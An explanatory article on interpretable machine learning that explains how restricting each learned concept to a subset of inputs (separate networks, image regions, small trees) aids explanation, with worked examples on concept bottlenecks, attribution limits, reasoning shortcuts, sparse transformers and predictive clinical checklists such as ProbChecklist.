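# Restricting which inputs each learned concept can use: separate networks, image regions and small decision trees as aids to explanation

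## What it means to restrict the inputs of a learned concept

Some machine-learning models first compute a small number of intermediate quantities, which researchers call concepts, and then predict from those alone. A concept is easier to explain if it can depend on only a few known measurements, such as one vital sign, one part of an image, or a handful of table columns. A designer can ensure this by giving the part of the model that computes the concept only those measurements as input.

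In *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming*, Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan (2024) predicted deaths in hospital from twenty-four hours of hourly intensive-care records. They used ten series for each patient: six vital signs (heart rate, mean and diastolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, temperature) and four blood tests (glucose, urea nitrogen, creatinine, white cell count). They built ten small neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that training tunes to fit known cases. Each network received a single series and computed two concepts from it. They call extractors of this sort "focused models". The two heart-rate concepts therefore depend only on the heart rate, whatever they turn out to represent. The more obvious design, a single network that takes in all ten series and computes twenty concepts,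 would allow any concept to mix the temperature at hour 3 with the creatinine at hour 20, and an observer could not tell from the design which ones did.

Each of the ten is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a series one time step at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its state. It computes each new state from the previous one and the new measurement. In a plain recurrent network, the influence of early measurements tends to fade. An LSTM adds gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state to keep, overwrite and pass on, so a measurement from the first hour can still have an effect at the last.

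Three measures can show whether splitting the model into ten networks makes its predictions worse. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, and recall is the share of patients who died whom it flags. About a quarter of the patients in this experiment's data died, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone has about 75% accuracy but zero recall. Both measures also depend on the cut-off between a "yes" and a "no". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

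### The definition and the guarantee

Write x for the full list of input features, where a feature is a single measured quantity: a pixel, a table column, or one variable at one time. The hospital model has 240 of them, ten series of twenty-four hours. A concept extractor ck computes concept k. Its input subset Sk lists the features it may read, and x[Sk] stands for those entries of x. The head h combines the concepts into a prediction y:

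y = h(c1(x[S1]), c2(x[S2]), …, cK(x[SK]))

In the hospital model, K is 20 and each subset holds 24 features. Two concepts share each series, so the subsets form ten identical pairs. The definition also allows subsets to overlap partially.

For any two inputs x and x′, if x[Sk] = x′[Sk], then concept k has the same value on both, because ck receives the same arguments. This guarantee needs no experimental confirmation, and it holds for every setting of the weights and for patients unlike any in the training data. The restriction also means that a feature in only one subset can affect the prediction y only through that subset's concept, and that a feature in no subset cannot affect y at all.

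The guarantee covers only the numbers that enter the extractor, which may differ from the measurements originally recorded. If an earlier processing step uses heart rate to fill a gap in the temperature record, the temperature concept also depends on heart rate. Separate inputs can also carry overlapping information. Mean blood pressure rises and falls with diastolic pressure, so two concepts that each use only one of these series may still convey much the same information.

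Restricting a learned concept to a small subset of the inputs gives a function that people can check. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, measure the effort of checking a function by the size of the table that lists its output for every combination of inputs. For yes-or-no inputs, the table doubles with each input added, so three inputs need 8 rows and thirty need more than a billion. Their argument is about functions of concepts, but the counting is the same for raw features. The restriction also removes some of the model's expressive power, meaning the range of functions it can represent.

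The idea is older than the phrase "focused models". *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) listed several ways to define concepts, including a Boolean mask, which is a matrix of zeros and ones in which each row selects some input features and adds them up. Its model predicts with a weighted sum of the concepts, and a second network computes the weights from the whole input. Masks would therefore restrict the concepts without restricting the prediction, because a feature outside every mask could still change the weights. In the formula above, the head takes only the concepts as input, so such a feature cannot affect the prediction.

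### What the guarantee leaves open

A network that takes twenty-four heart rates as input might compute the highest value, the trend over the day, the variability, or some mixture that clinicians have no word for. In each case, restricting the inputs guarantees that the concept is computed only from those heart rates, but not which quantity it represents.

The best-known attempt to settle what a learned concept means is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out in its modern form. People choose the concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. One network g predicts the concepts from the input, and a head f predicts the answer from the concepts, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer was a grade of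 arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the grade changes. The model's accuracy was close to an ordinary network's. On the X-rays, the typical error of the grade was 0.418 with both parts trained together, against 0.441 for an ordinary network; on a task with 200 bird species, the model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5%.

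A concept bottleneck model names its concepts but lets g use any pixel to predict any of them. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured how much pixels outside a concept's region can change its predicted value. They made simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions, and used the shape at each position as the concepts. The shapes were independent of one another, so looking at other positions could not help a network predict a concept. For each concept, they searched for the largest change in its predicted value that they could cause by altering only pixels outside its region. They call the average of these changes over the concepts locality leakage. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was at least 0.4 for every network they tried and above 0.9 for seven-layer networks, although all the networks predicted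 every concept perfectly on ordinary images.

Locality leakage measures how much a concept's prediction can change when the image is altered outside the concept's region, so an extractor that receives only that region is guaranteed to score exactly 0. The altered images can be unlike any real photograph, so high scores may considerably overstate how much the rest of the image affects the prediction in everyday use. Still, they show that an accurate concept prediction isn't necessarily based on the right part of the image.

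A correctly named concept can still carry more information than its name suggests. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training only requires each component to be sufficient for predicting its concept, so in the worst case a component could encode the entire input. The risk is greatest with soft concepts, which reach the head as probabilities or scores instead of as yes or no. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), soft concepts trained together with the head can encode information about the answer beyond the presence or absence of each concept. Restricting a concept to a subset of the inputs doesn't prevent this, but it does limit the extra information, so a heart-rate concept that uses only the heart-rate series can carry at most what is in that series.

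How the head uses a concept is also left open. It may ignore the concept, count it for or against the prediction, or use it only in combination with another. A reader can see this directly when the head is very simple, like the one in the hospital model, which counts how many concepts hold and compares the count with a threshold. But a correct prediction does not prove that the concepts mean what their labels suggest. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that uses two concepts, "zero" and "one", to decide whether a digit is even. If the extractors swap the two concepts and the head has learned the swap as well, every answer is still correct.

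### Hard and soft restriction

The restriction in the hospital model is hard, meaning that features outside the subset cannot affect the concept at all. Separate networks are one way to enforce this, but some familiar kinds of model have such a restriction built in. A convolutional network, for example, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a unit in the first layer depends on 9 pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3-by-3 block of first-layer units, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer depends on 7 by 7. This area is the unit's receptive field, and no pixel outside it can affect the unit. In a deep network the field grows until it covers much or all of the image, so a designer who wants a narrow field has to limit its growth or crop the image beforehand.

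A decision tree is restricted differently, by the number of questions it contains. Each path through the tree is a sequence of questions that compare one feature with a threshold (is the creatinine above 2?), and it ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree with three questions on each path contains at most seven questions, so it can depend on at most seven features, however many the table has.

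Soft restriction works through the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a fully connected network, where every unit depends on the entire input, and adds two penalties to this objective. Both use gradients, which measure how much a unit's output would change if one feature changed slightly. The first penalty is the sum of the absolute gradients of each unit, which pushes the unit to rely on a few features. The second grows when two units have similar gradient patterns, which pushes them to rely on different features. Jeffares and colleagues used the penalties to improve predictions on tabular data, and Makhija and colleagues adopted them to make concepts easier to interpret.

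Penalties of this kind do not guarantee that a unit will ignore an unwanted feature. They are averaged over training examples and compete with predictive error, so the unit may still depend on the feature weakly everywhere, or strongly on inputs that training never covered. Raman and colleagues tried two general-purpose training remedies for leakage, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and adversarial training (which exposes the network to deliberately altered images). Neither brought locality leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

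How the subset is chosen is separate from how strictly the model keeps to it. Makhija and colleagues decided before training which series each network would receive. A designer's choice can also be enforced softly. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) describes an earlier method, Right for the Right Reasons, that constrains the model's gradients on features someone has marked as irrelevant. TANGOS learns the subset from the data and enforces it softly. A decision tree also learns which features to use from the data, but once training ends, the columns it never tests have no effect. A designer's subset is known in advance and stays the same when the model is retrained on new patients, whereas a learned subset has to be read off the finished model and may change with the sample.

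All these subsets are the same for every input, which suits a table column or a vital sign better than a bird's wing. A wing appears in different places in different photographs, so a fixed rectangle of pixels would contain the wing in some and sky in others. Raman and colleagues therefore define a concept's region separately for each image.

Ordinary feature selection is a weaker restriction than limiting each concept's inputs separately, because it picks one set of features for the whole model. Makhija and colleagues also selected features, keeping ten series and dropping the others, mainly because the computation needed to train their model grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With selection alone, each of the twenty concepts could have depended on all 240 numbers, but giving each network its own series cut that to 24.

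### The contrast with saliency maps

A more common way to find out which inputs matter is to train an unrestricted model and examine it afterwards. For images, this can be done with a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) highlights the areas of an image that count towards a given class by computing the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and displaying its size as brightness. Later feature attribution methods assign an importance score to each feature in more elaborate ways. All of these methods estimate how much each feature matters to a trained model on a particular input, whereas a restriction to a subset of features is part of the model's design and holds for every input.

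A feature's attribution score can be zero even when the feature matters. Two of the most popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. For example, if a model computes f(x) = x² − x from a single feature, its output is 0 both at the baseline x = 0 and at the input x = 1, so the feature's score must be 0, even though increasing x from 1 raises the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably rich classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, nobody can rely on complete and linear methods to beat random guessing about whether the output responds to a feature. "Linear" means, roughly, that in a purely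 additive model each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, but a gradient describes only very small changes, and a network's output may be flat around one patient and steep a short distance away.

Correlated features are a further difficulty because equally good models can rely to different degrees on, say, mean and diastolic blood pressure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features is faithful, stable and complete at once. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods' explanations barely change when the model's parameters do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes these problems to standard training, which optimises for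 prediction and does nothing to make after-the-fact methods succeed, though they can in principle.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading attribution scores can be. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs and placed a translucent watermark in the upper part of some images. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version did learn to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer indicated the animal. Yet across five attribution methods, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45%. Even networks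 trained without watermarks appeared to rely on them. A hard restriction would make such estimates unnecessary, because an extractor that does not receive the upper part of the image cannot respond to a watermark there.

Attribution can show which of the permitted features mattered for a particular patient, which an input subset alone cannot. Makhija and colleagues gave each network a single series but still used gradients to see which hours of the heart-rate record a concept responded to.

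## What a model with restricted inputs can and cannot represent

A model with restricted concepts can predict badly because the concepts leave out information that the prediction needs, or because the head cannot combine them correctly. Barbiero and colleagues rule out the first problem with the condition that the concepts should carry about as much information about the answer as the full input does. A model that meets this condition can still predict badly if its head is too weak.

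At one extreme, a free head can assign any answer to any combination of concept values. At the other, a counting head, like the hospital checklist's, outputs yes when at least T of its concepts hold.

If the head can compute any function, restricting the inputs does not by itself limit what the model can represent, provided that every feature belongs to some subset and the concepts are detailed enough. Each extractor could copy its features and leave the rest to the head. Such a model would be as hard to explain as an unrestricted network, because all the complexity would have moved into the head. The restriction does limit the model once the concepts are coarse or the head is simple, and those are the conditions under which people can hope to follow the model.

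### Two digits

Let D1 and D2 be two independent digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so there are 100 equally likely pairs. Each concept extractor receives only one of the digits.

The first task is to decide whether D1 is larger than D2, which is true of 45 of the 100 pairs. Suppose each digit has a single yes-or-no concept, "D1 is at least 4" and "D2 is at most 5", and the head outputs yes only when both hold. It then outputs yes for 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. Three of these are wrong, (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5), and the other 33 are right. The model therefore outputs no for 45 − 33 = 12 pairs where D1 is larger, which brings the total to 15 errors, or 85% accuracy.

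No other pair of yes-or-no concepts does better with any head. Heads that use only one concept, or that test whether the two agree, reach at most 75%. Heads that output yes when at least one concept holds reach at most 82%. For heads that output yes only when both concepts hold, the best concepts are always cut-offs, because a larger D1 or a smaller D2 can only make "yes" a better answer. No combination of cut-offs gives more than 85%.

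Since the head was free, the concepts cause this loss. Each value of D1 has a different set of correct answers (a 3 is larger than 0, 1 and 2, while a 4 is also larger than 3), so an exact model has to tell all ten values apart. One yes-or-no concept sorts them into only two groups. Four concepts per digit could encode the digit in binary, and a free head could then be exact.

A counting head can be exact too, with nine concepts per digit. For D1 they are "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 9", and exactly D1 of them hold. For D2 they are "at most 0" up to "at most 8", and exactly 9 − D2 of them hold. The count is therefore

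D1 + 9 − D2,

which is 10 or more exactly when D1 is larger than D2. For the digits 7 and 4 the count is 7 + 5 = 12, so the output is yes. For 4 and 4 it is 4 + 5 = 9, so the output is no. A checklist that requires 10 of these 18 concepts never errs.

Now change the task to deciding whether D1 + D2 is odd. One concept per digit, "this digit is odd", is enough for a free head, which outputs yes when exactly one of the two holds. A counting head cannot do this with any number of concepts. Write a(D1) for the number of D1's concepts that hold and b(D2) for the number of D2's. To be right on all four pairs made of the digits 0 and 1, the head would need

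a(0) + b(1) ≥ T and a(1) + b(0) ≥ T,
a(0) + b(0) < T and a(1) + b(1) < T.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four terms sum to at least 2T, but adding the two in the second shows that they sum to less than 2T, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. The same argument holds for any even and odd value of D1 combined with any even and odd value of D2. Pairing the digits as 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 divides the 100 pairs into 25 blocks of four, each with at least one error, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Giving the concepts different weights would not help, because the proof relies only on the head adding a number from D1 to a number from D2. A checklist with the two concepts "D1 is odd" and "D2 is odd" and a threshold of 1 reaches 75%, because it is wrong only on the 25 pairs where both digits are odd.

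In this second task, the concepts keep all the relevant information and the head causes the whole loss. A designer could fix this with a richer head, or with one extractor that receives both digits and computes "the sum is odd". Either way, some part of the model has to process the two digits together.

### How much an additive head loses

For heads that output a plain sum of functions, each reading one input subset, the loss has an exact formula. Additive models built from small decision trees are of this kind. The formula comes from functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions. For two features:

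f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

The constant f0 is the average of f. The main effect f1(x1) is the average of f over x2, with x1 held fixed, minus f0, and f2(x2) is defined the same way with x1 and x2 swapped. The interaction f12 is what remains of f after subtracting f0, f1 and f2. With more features, there is a term for every group of features.

If the features are independent of one another, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. An additive model can reproduce every term whose features all lie within one subset, but it cannot capture any part of the others. Its smallest possible mean squared error is therefore the total variance of the interactions that no subset contains.

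Suppose y = x1 + x2 + x1x2, where x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With x1 fixed, the average of y over x2 is x1, because x2 and x1x2 both average to zero. The main effects are thus x1 and x2, and the interaction is x1x2. Each of the three has variance 1, so a model with one feature per subset can capture at most two thirds of the variance, however flexible its functions are. With a subset that contains both features, the model can also capture the last third.

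The share depends on the data as well as on the formula. If both features have mean 3 instead of 0, the product x1x2 mostly rises and falls with each feature separately. Writing x1 = 3 + z1 and x2 = 3 + z2 gives y = 15 + 4z1 + 4z2 + z1z2. Each main effect now has variance 16 and the interaction has variance 1, so one-feature subsets capture 32/33 of the variance, or 97%.

Applying a threshold to an additive model's sum can let it represent a concept that the sum alone cannot. Coded as 1 or 0, "D1 is larger than D2" has variance 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The two main effects, which rise by 0.1 for each step up in D1 or down in D2, have variance 0.0825 each, so an additive model that outputs its sum directly loses a third of the variance. The 18-item checklist is still perfect, because "D1 is larger than D2" is a threshold on the additive quantity D1 − D2. A threshold is not enough for "D1 + D2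 is odd". Its main effects are zero, because half of the sums are odd for any fixed value of D1 or D2, and no threshold on an additive score exceeds 75% accuracy. The interaction variance is therefore exactly what a head that outputs a sum loses, but for a head that counts and compares, it indicates only a possible loss.

Correlation between the features usually makes the loss smaller and the explanation less definite. If x1 and x2 are always equal, x1x2 equals x1², which a one-feature function can compute. If the two are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the best additive model of y = x1 + x2 + x1x2 misses about 11% of the variance, compared with a third when they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9 it misses less than half a percent. However, the model's terms are now correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the variance of its predictions,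 and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. When x1 and x2 are equal, a model may put the squared term in the function of x1, in the function of x2, or half in each. These models make identical predictions but produce different plots of the two functions.

### Why the less expressive model may predict better

When a model is trained on a finite sample, its expected squared error on new cases is the sum of noise that no model can predict, squared bias, and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over possible training samples. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Removing inputs from a concept tends to raise the bias and lower the variance.

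The balance is easy to calculate for a small regression. Suppose y = x1 + x2 + b·x1x2 plus noise of variance 1, with independent features as before, and we estimate the coefficients by least squares from n cases. Each estimated coefficient adds roughly 1/n to the expected error. Leaving out the interaction removes that 1/n but adds b². If b is 0.1, b² is 0.01, so the model without the interaction predicts better below about 100 cases and worse above that.

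The more interactions a model leaves out, the more its variance falls. Ten features form 45 pairs, and estimating an effect for every pair adds about 45/n to the variance of the predictions. With 1,000 cases, leaving out all the pairs improves prediction unless together they contribute a variance of more than about 0.045. The 240 features of the hospital model form 28,680 pairs. Neural networks don't fit one coefficient per pair, and penalties on their weights also reduce variance, so only an experiment can show whether the lower variance outweighs the added bias on a given dataset. Restriction helps most when the subsets keep strongly interacting features together and data are scarce, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias from a missing interaction.

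### Whether restriction fixes what a concept means

Limiting what an extractor can represent also limits how a model can reach the right answers through the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a review of this problem, works through the smallest case. An input shows two bits, and the label is their XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The model learns one concept for each bit, and a fixed head outputs the XOR of the two concepts. Training supplies labels for the XOR but not for the individual bits.

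Suppose that both extractors receive both bits. Each of the four possible inputs can then lead to any of the four pairs of concept values, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from true bits to concepts. To fit the labels, a map must send (0, 0) and (1, 1) to pairs of equal values, with two options for each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to pairs of unequal values, again with two options for each. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps, and all of them predict perfectly. Here are three of them:

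| True bits | Label | Intended concepts | Second concept holds the answer | Both concepts inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the fourth column, the first concept is always 0 and the second equals the final answer. A reader who interpreted the second concept as the second bit would be misled.

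If each extractor receives only its own bit, it can compute just four functions: always 0, always 1, a copy of the bit, or its inverse. Two extractors therefore allow 4 × 4 = 16 possible maps. Any map with a constant concept fails because the label depends on both bits. Copying one bit and inverting the other gets every label wrong. Only two maps predict every label correctly, one that copies both bits and one that inverts both. The restriction thus eliminates 14 of the 15 wrong solutions, but the remaining one gets both concepts wrong on every input.

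Revealing the true value of one bit in one example resolves the remaining ambiguity by excluding the inverted map. Without the restriction, revealing both true bits of one input only halves the number of surviving maps, so all four combinations need annotation. A learned head would allow more incorrect maps, because copying one bit and inverting the other also fits if the head outputs 1 when the concepts are equal.

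Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts because the concepts yield the right labels without having the intended meanings. The term comes from work on neuro-symbolic models, in which neural networks extract concepts and a logical rule, usually given in advance, computes the answer. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the number of ways to fit the labels perfectly. They assumed that the input determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the training data cover every combination of concepts. If n combinations produce the same label, an unrestricted extractor can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possible mappings. Multiplying over the labels gives 2² × 2² = 16 perfect fits for the two bits and more than 10⁷⁸ for the sum of two digits. More examples of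 the same kind cannot reduce these numbers, because the formula already assumes complete data.

They then checked how often training ends in a shortcut by training three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits. The data included every combination of bits or digits. For each kind of model and task, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When one extractor processed all the bits or digits together, all the runs on the bits and 83% to 100% of the runs on the digits learned a shortcut. When the extractor processed each bit or digit separately, none of the runs did.

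That perfect score is also partly due to the constraint that the same network handled every position. If it inverts one of three bits, it inverts them all, which reverses the XOR, so inversion no longer fits. Three separate networks could still invert any two of the bits without changing the XOR, which leaves three shortcuts besides the intended solution. For the digits, separate networks would have been enough. To keep every sum right, one network would have to overstate every digit by a fixed amount and the other understate every digit by the same amount, which would push some digits outside the range from 0 to 9. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports a test by Wang and colleagues (2023) for a shared network. When all the concepts have the same value, the head must give a different answer for each value. Addition passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all differ. The XOR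 of two bits fails, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

Shortcuts return when the training data has gaps. Marconato and colleagues repeated the addition task with models that processed the digits separately, but trained them on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits. A model can, for example, read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get every training sum of even digits right. It would read 4 + 8 as 5 + 7, which is also 12. Marconato and colleagues count 49 readings of the ten digits that fit all the training sums, though solving their equations for values from 0 to 9 gives 36. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100 here, were 85 to 99 for the sums and less than 1 for the digits.

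In photographs, finding the right region for each concept is a further difficulty. On a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model trained only on the correct actions scored 71 for actions and 39 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68. A typical error is to confuse pedestrians with red lights, since both mean "stop". This causes harm only when the concepts are reused elsewhere, such as in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency. Restricting the red-light extractor to the traffic light would prevent the error, but it requires a box around the light in every image. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, such boxes are seldom available, and automatic detectors introduce errors of their own.

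Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study how to tell before training whether a task allows shortcuts. They ask whether the rules leave exactly one way to assign meanings to the network's outputs. Their algorithm always finds the correct answer, but they prove that the question is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. No known method is fast in every case. A quicker check is whether any two meanings can be swapped without violating a rule. Takemura and colleagues show that ruling out such swaps is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts, because three or more meanings may still be able to rotate among themselves.

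All these results compare the learned concepts with a list of true ones. The hospital model has no such list, so it cannot have shortcuts in the strict sense, but a similar ambiguity remains because swapping two concepts never changes a count. If a designer had twenty meanings in mind, a single network with access to all ten vital-sign series could produce them in any of 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A separate network for each series ties each concept to the right vital sign, so only the two concepts from the same series can be swapped, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orders.

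### A measured trade-off inside language models

The calculations above give limits for small, known functions. For a large network, researchers have to measure how much a restriction reduces performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a related design in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit took its input from only a few others.

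The researchers measured ease of explanation on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the rest still performed well. They call what remained a circuit, and they counted its connections. In one model, the circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough for the researchers to trace each one.

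With the total number of weights fixed, including the zeros, forcing more of them to zero made the average circuit smaller but increased the error in predicting the next piece of code. Larger models improved this trade-off. When the total number of weights grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, circuits shrank and predictions improved, because the same number of connections could be spread over more units. At equal prediction error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

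A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that sparse models of this type will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. The size of a circuit is only a stand-in for how well people understand it, and in the harder tasks some units still served several purposes.

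The design restricts connections inside the network, not inputs, so it does not provide the kind of guarantee a focused model has. A unit with few incoming connections can still depend on the whole text through the units before it. For example, the researchers traced a circuit that decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One of its units averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so every earlier symbol affects the result. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did then close nested lists with one bracket too few.

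## Checklists with a separate network for each input

Makhija and colleagues call their hospital model ProbChecklist, and they also built a version for images. Its extractors are focused models, which narrow "the set of features that can contribute to a given concept", and its head is a checklist that requires at least T of M concepts to hold. In their tests, the model predicted about as well as models with less readable heads. But they could not tell what a concept meant just from knowing which series it used.

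### Checklists learned from tables

Prediction by counting dates back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess used it to predict success on parole. In medicine, panels of experts usually write the items by hand, or analysts fit a regression and round its weights. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (Zhang, Morris and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a computer to search for the most accurate checklist.

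Their input is a table of yes-or-no columns, such as "at least one admission in the past year". A solver chooses the columns and threshold that give the fewest errors on the training data. This is an integer programming problem, because every choice is a whole number. The solver discards groups of candidates once it can show that none of them beats the best checklist so far. If it runs out of time, it reports a lower bound on the error of any checklist. On a heart-disease dataset, for example, it found a checklist with 13.6% training error and showed that no checklist could get below about 6.2%.

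One of the resulting checklists predicts that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days if at least three of these six items hold:

- one or more admissions in the past year
- 14 or more bed days
- a stay of 8 or more days
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

The checklist was wrong on 33.9% of test cases, against 33.0% for logistic regression and 36.6% for XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Zhang and colleagues balanced the two outcomes, so a constant answer would be wrong half the time. Checklists compared less well with the other models on some of the seven clinical tasks. For predicting deaths among patients with kidney failure, the checklist's error was 33.8%, against 30.9% for logistic regression and 25.3% for XGBoost. Zhang and colleagues also warn against choosing a checklist only because it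 is supposedly interpretable, and say that user studies are the way to check such claims.

Each item in these checklists depends on one column of the table, so a reader can tell what the item means from the column's name and cut-off. But someone has to supply the columns. A heart-rate record is 24 numbers, so an analyst must first reduce it to a mean or a last value, and the checklist cannot use anything that this summary leaves out. *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2022) let the solver choose the cut-offs for continuous columns, but someone still had to supply the columns. *Fair Multimodal Checklists for Interpretable Clinical Time Series Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added images and shapelets, which are short characteristic stretches of a curve. ProbChecklist goes further by training neural networks to learn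 what to extract from each series.

### From measurements to a yes or no

Neural networks learn by many small changes to their weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. With a checklist, a small change to a weight almost never changes how many items hold, so it doesn't show which direction reduces the error. ProbChecklist therefore trains with probabilities and rounds them only at the end.

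For each of its concepts, each extractor outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the model treats as the probability that the concept holds. The model computes the probability that at least T of the M concepts hold, treating the concepts as independent. Makhija and colleagues take the method from probabilistic logic programming, in which a program assigns probabilities to basic facts and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that make a conclusion true.

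Suppose there are three concepts with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the checklist requires two. Four combinations lead to a yes:

| Concepts that hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 |
| First and second only | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 |
| First and third only | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 |
| Second and third only | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 |

The probability of a yes is the sum, 0.624. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the patient died, the loss is −ln 0.624 = 0.47. If the patient survived, it is −ln 0.376 = 0.98, so training changes the weights to lower the probability of a yes.

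How strongly training adjusts a concept depends on how likely that concept is to decide the outcome. The first concept decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two holds, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Raising the first concept's probability by 0.01 therefore raises the probability of a yes by 0.0056. The second concept decides the outcome with probability 0.74, and the third with probability 0.42.

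The extractors therefore influence one another during training even though they share no inputs. What the heart-rate network learns depends on what the blood-pressure networks already detect. The finished heart-rate concept still responds only to heart rate, but retraining the model with different series alongside heart rate could produce a different concept.

After training, each probability above a cut-off becomes a yes and every other one becomes a no. With a cut-off of 0.5, the three concepts above become yes, yes and no, so two hold and the answer is yes. Rounding can reverse an answer. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the chance that at least two concepts hold is 0.648, but after rounding only one holds, so the checklist outputs no. Makhija and colleagues tune the cut-off on validation data, cases set aside from training.

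### The cost of listing every combination

Three concepts have 8 combinations, but M concepts have 2^M, and each combination requires a product of M numbers. The amount of computation therefore grows as M × 2^M. The hospital model's 20 concepts have about a million combinations, so the table listing them has 21 million entries. With 30 concepts it has 32 billion, which Makhija and colleagues give as the most that a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory can hold. They therefore kept ten series in each clinical test and learned at most three concepts from each series. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they chose ten of 34 series by the size of their weights in a logistic regression. A series that matters only in combination with another can get a small weight in the regression, so this selection favours data in which separate extractors lose little.

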